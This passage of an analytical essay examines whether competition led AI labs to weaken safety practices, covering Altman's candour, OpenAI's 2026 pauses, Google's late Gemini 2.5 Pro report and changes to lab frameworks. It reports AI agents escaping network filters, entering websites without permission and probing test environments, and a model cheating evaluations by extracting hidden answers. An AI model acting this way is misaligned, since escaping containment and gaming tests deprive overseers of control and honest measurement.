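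How serious that attempt was depends on what Altman believed. If he knew the lawyers had given no such opinion, he tried to get a model past a safety check whose purpose he understood, which would be the clearest sign of knowing neglect in the four episodes. If he had misunderstood Kwon, Murati caught a mistake. She testified that the statement was untrue, which is consistent with either possibility. She also described a wider pattern. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* that when lawyers asked whether she had found Altman candid by the autumn of 2023, she answered "Not always".

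Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who voted to fire Altman, described similar doubts in a deposition, parts of which the jury saw on 7 May: "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." Reports of her testimony give these doubts in general terms and do not quote her on the legal department or GPT-4 Turbo. She also said that Altman had not told the directors about the decision to launch ChatGPT in 2022. If so, they could not have asked beforehand whether anyone had reviewed it. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the launch, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for another of Musk's companies and has four children with him, but her evidence on this point matches McCauley's.

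Neither episode shows that competition was the motive. The reported testimony includes no reason for Microsoft's early launch in India, though Bing's competition with Google might have been one. Murati did not connect Altman's statement to a rival, and she called her criticism of him "completely management related". She now runs a competitor of OpenAI, which gives her some interest in harming it, but she also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive.

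### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI has more recently stopped work repeatedly for safety reasons, which is some evidence against the view that competition drives labs to cut safety corners. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. A limited trial among the company's own staff revealed new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed, so it suspended access and built new tests.

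After its models broke into Hugging Face that month, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused any AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gives another reason for caution, which is early evidence that a forthcoming model called Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Fortune notes that the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level.

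OpenAI stopped part of its work, but Anthropic, its closest rival, publicly declined to do the same. Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report and said a pause was unnecessary while those safeguards held.

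OpenAI paused training a second time in September. On the 20th, an AI agent that was supposed to be training on a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network's filters and sent questions to a public chatbot. Monitoring software noticed within 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI then extended the stop to all training and evaluation of its most capable models. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) reports that before resuming, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and then attack the system itself to look for others. Neither condition depended on what rivals did. During the pause, OpenAI had its own agents try to escape from the test environments, and they found weaknesses it had not known about. Training resumed on 1 October.

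OpenAI also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, saying on 28 September that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

These decisions show that a lab can stop, at least briefly, while competitors carry on. They are weaker evidence that a lab would accept a longer or more damaging stop. The September pause lasted 11 days, and Greenblatt's prediction that labs would not wait concerned delays of years. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny, because it had just admitted that its agents had entered government websites without permission, and because AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after it announced the delay. Altman seems to have preferred a joint stop. According to Siddiqui (2026),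 in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, he told staff in early September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs, although agreement could be difficult.

The reason for the September pause fits the flawed-evidence account well. OpenAI had prepared a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet," the company wrote, as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The assumption was false, and no one has suggested that OpenAI knew this when it started the run. Its leaders relied on the flawed safety case until they could see the danger, and then they stopped, much as Dai would expect.

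OpenAI has since made such arguments more central to its rules. It wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI developers cannot yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

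OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. A model must pass a safety review, covering both the model and its safeguards, before it moves from one stage to the next, according to the fullest press account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026, in Japanese). The Safety Advisory Group may check these decisions, and a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit parent, oversees them. A release before any review, like the one in India that Campbell described, would clearly break rules like these, but OpenAI wrote the rules and decides whether a model has passed.

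Outside testers partly check those decisions, and they now have more access than they used to. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it the final checkpoint, a version without the usual guardrails, and the model's unedited reasoning. That addresses one of the complaints about o3, although OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's summary before publication. In October, Anthropic let six METR employees work in its offices with its internal tools but kept the right to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

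Public accounts of these arrangements cover access more than the number of days testers get, so it is hard to tell whether the time pressure of 2025 has eased. More time would not have solved METR's main difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated on its tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's abilities therefore depended heavily on how many cheating attempts the testers caught and how they scored them.

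## Did labs miss or rewrite their published safety promises?

Critics also accuse labs of breaking their promises to publish test results. The best-documented case is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro's missing report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" version. Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, Kavukcuoglu (2025), in *Gemini 2.5*, called it the company's most intelligent model and wrote that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Google first offered it on AI Studio, its developer platform, and to paying users of the Gemini app, according to VentureBeat's *Google releases most intelligent model to date, Gemini 2.5 Pro*. Within days, still without having published a model card, the company opened it to hundreds of millions of free users and wrote on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap", as TIME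 later reported.

On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a model card was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had not published a card because the release was experimental, meaning a limited release to collect feedback and improve the model. She added that Google had already run safety tests and would publish a card when the model went into full production. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported on 9 April, in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, that Google had still not published a card and had not answered when they asked whether the British or American government's AI institute had evaluated the model.

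Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, counted six pages. The card listed tests for dangerous capabilities but gave no results from them, and Google promised a separate report soon. Google added those results on 28 April. The full technical report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), is dated 17 June, twelve weeks after the launch.

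On 29 August, the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter in which 60 UK parliamentarians accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust". *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now has 63 signatories, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. It asks Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timeline for future safety reports, and to state which government agencies and outside groups test each model, and when.

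Google DeepMind replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments". It said outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. But Google told TIME it had shared the model with AISI only after the release on 25 March.

### Does an experimental release count?

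The companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to assess a model's risks before "deploying" it, but the text published by the UK government does not define that word. The parliamentarians argued that a model anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense". Their reading better fits the purpose of the promise, which is to prevent severe harm. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can get it from an experimental model as easily as from a finished one. A rollout to hundreds of millions of people was also not limited in any ordinary sense.

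Google's model card also weakens the distinction. The April card was for a model called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview", but Google said in a footnote added in May that this was the experimental version from March. The card therefore described a model people had already been using for three weeks. If Google had finished the tests by 25 March, it didn't need to collect feedback before publishing the results.

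Even if Google did deploy the model in March, it did not necessarily break its promises by publishing late. At Seoul, the companies promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations and to explain how, "if at all," outsiders take part in assessing risks, but they set no deadline. The White House commitments, which Nolan and Kahn think almost certainly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, set none either. A strict release-day deadline might also lead a lab to rush its tests. Still, most people would expect a company that promises safety reports for its new models to publish them around the time of release. Google could have announced a different timetable in advance, but it explained its approach only after reporters asked about the missing card.

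### Testing, publishing and outside access

Leaving a model untested, withholding the results, and giving outsiders access too late are separate failings, though critics often conflate them. Google clearly published its results late and gave at least one important outside tester late access. It is much less certain whether Google also left tests undone.

Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the think tank Center for Democracy and Technology, said the thin card suggested that Google "hadn't finished its safety testing before releasing its most powerful model". He said Google might instead have finished the tests but now had a policy of withholding the results until the model was available to all users.

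Google has always said that it tested the model first, and it wrote in the April card that evaluations "were held prior to release". The timing of its tests for the most dangerous abilities is harder to establish. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model might pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards, and sets lower alert thresholds as an early warning. The 9 May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) says that tests of the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, "gave us confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach" the critical levels. It then gives results for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, without dating the tests.

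In the May version, Google also removed the words "prior to release" from its sentence about evaluations. It may only have been tidying the text, since the card now covered two versions of the model. But the passage about Gemini 2.0 leaves open the possibility that Google launched the new model relying partly on tests of the old one, and completed the full set afterwards.

That would be consistent with the framework. Google sets its alert thresholds low enough that, if one model stays below them, Google expects no model to reach a critical level before the next regular tests. This method assumes that abilities grow fairly smoothly. The assumption held for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which passed the alert threshold for helping people carry out cyberattacks but reached no critical level. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its work on safeguards. If a model's abilities jumped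 further than Google expected, the company could release a dangerous model while sincerely believing that its earlier tests had ruled out the danger. That would fit the flawed-evidence account better than the race-centred one.

Google clearly published its safety information late. People used the model for 22 days without a model card and for 34 days without any results from the tests for dangerous abilities. Google knew by 2 April that this information was missing, because reporters were asking about it.

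The record on outside access is more mixed. Google told TIME that its outside testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but the tests described in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) used a preview version from 6 May, six weeks after the launch. Those testers had several weeks with the model, compared with the days that o3's testers reportedly got, and could turn off its safety filters, but they did not test the final version. In Google's own tests, the May preview solved 4 of the 12 hardest hacking challenges and a later version solved 6, which suggests that the versions were not quite interchangeable.

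Giving AISI late access did not clearly breach the Seoul commitments either. They call for outside evaluations only "as appropriate", and the government they mention is that of the company's home country, which for Google is the United States. But if AISI did not have the model before the launch, it could not have warned Google about a danger in time.

Bankston blamed the thin documentation on a "race to the bottom". Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Nolan and Kahn that companies felt more pressure than before to be first and to dominate. Neither was a Google insider. Google's post on X shows that it was in a hurry, and waiting for the paperwork might have delayed the launch, but no Google employee in the published accounts says that a rival was the reason.

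### Other missing and thin reports

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and announced that it would not publish a safety report for it. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because the company's reasoning models, such as o3, did better on many benchmarks. The Seoul text gives this argument some support, since it covers only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models".

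But OpenAI also promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. GPT-4o's safety evaluation had found certain risks below the level that would block a release, and Kahn and Nolan point out that without a report, outsiders cannot know whether GPT-4.1 exceeded that level. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) report that Miranda Bogen, a colleague of Bankston's, complained that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish.

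Nolan (2025) notes in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that Meta published a card for Llama 4, but that it was about as short and sparse as Google's first one. Her article includes no explanation from Meta. TIME reports that OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after the launch in February 2025, the same delay as Google's. It also reports that Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 in July and had published no safety report for it by late August. Competition might explain why several rivals missed similar promises within a few months, but so might the fact that the promises were voluntary and nobody could penalise a company for breaking them.

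### Safety rules that mention rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic have given better evidence of their motives than any late report could, by writing competitors into their safety rules.

OpenAI did so on 15 April 2025, when it replaced the first version of its Preparedness Framework. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company wrote that it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before relying on this clause, OpenAI would have to meet four conditions:

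1. Confirm rigorously that the risks have actually changed.
2. Acknowledge publicly that it is making an adjustment.
3. Conclude that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. Keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

The new framework was looser in other ways too. OpenAI dropped its "medium" limit and would now consider deploying a "high" risk model with enough safeguards. It also stopped testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that the company no longer required tests of fine-tuned models. It had reportedly already stopped running those tests on its newer models. He accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad overall that it had updated the framework.

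Anthropic made a bigger change on 24 February 2026, when it announced a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy without the commitment to pause training (Anthropic, 2026). The policy, which dates from 2023, had required the company to pause "if our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company also turned some of its own requirements, including the demanding RAND Security Level 4 standard, into recommendations for the whole industry. It did not lower any safeguard already in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now provides for risk reports and external review, and has an appendix entitled "Commitments Related to Competitors".

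Anthropic publicly attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats an executive's remark to TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". According to GovAI, Anthropic thinks that some commitments work only if other companies match them, because otherwise it might fall behind, which it believes would be bad for safety.

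People disagree about whether this broke a promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, defends the change. It points out that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones, but concedes that people could easily get the impression of a binding pledge. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger TheZvi, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think Anthropic broke its commitments. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI broke the Seoul agreement by changing its own rules, since both did so publicly and gave reasons.

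Critics took OpenAI's clause as an admission that competition lowers standards. "What really governs their decisions is competitive pressure—not safety," Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, told Goldman and Kahn. But the clause has a reasonable defense. If a rival has released a model that gives real help with biological weapons and has no safeguards, anyone who wants that help can already get it, so OpenAI would prevent little harm by holding back a similar model with better safeguards.

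This reasoning is much weaker for loss of control. If one lab has released a model that nobody can control, a second such model adds to the danger, even if its maker was more careful. The clause also lets OpenAI judge whether its own conditions are met while its sales are at stake. If every lab had a similar rule, one careless release could lower standards across the industry, as each company settled for being slightly safer than the worst. Askell and her co-authors described much the same dynamic in 2019.

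Anthropic's argument is broader, because the company withdrew its promise without waiting for a rival to release something dangerous. The argument depends on the belief that the world is safer with Anthropic at the front of the field, similar to Greenblatt's case for a relatively careful lab staying in the race. This may be true of Anthropic, but any lab could believe the same about itself.

A rule can be a sensible response to competition and still show that competition lowered a company's standards. Anthropic's statements are unusually direct evidence of this, because the company cited rivals as a reason for dropping a precaution it understood. But that precaution was a promise about a future situation, not a test of a particular model. When Anthropic declined to follow OpenAI's pause in August 2026, it said that its safeguards were adequate, not that competition left it no choice. OpenAI's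 clause is weaker evidence because it only permits a future change. Any use of the clause will be public if OpenAI keeps to its own conditions.

### Legal duties

Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a US watchdog that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

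The law already requires some disclosure. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has required developers to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

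OpenAI now has a separate document for its legal obligations, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, alongside its voluntary framework. In its announcement, OpenAI listed "harmful manipulation" among the risks the new document covers, which is close to the persuasion risk it dropped from the voluntary framework in 2025.
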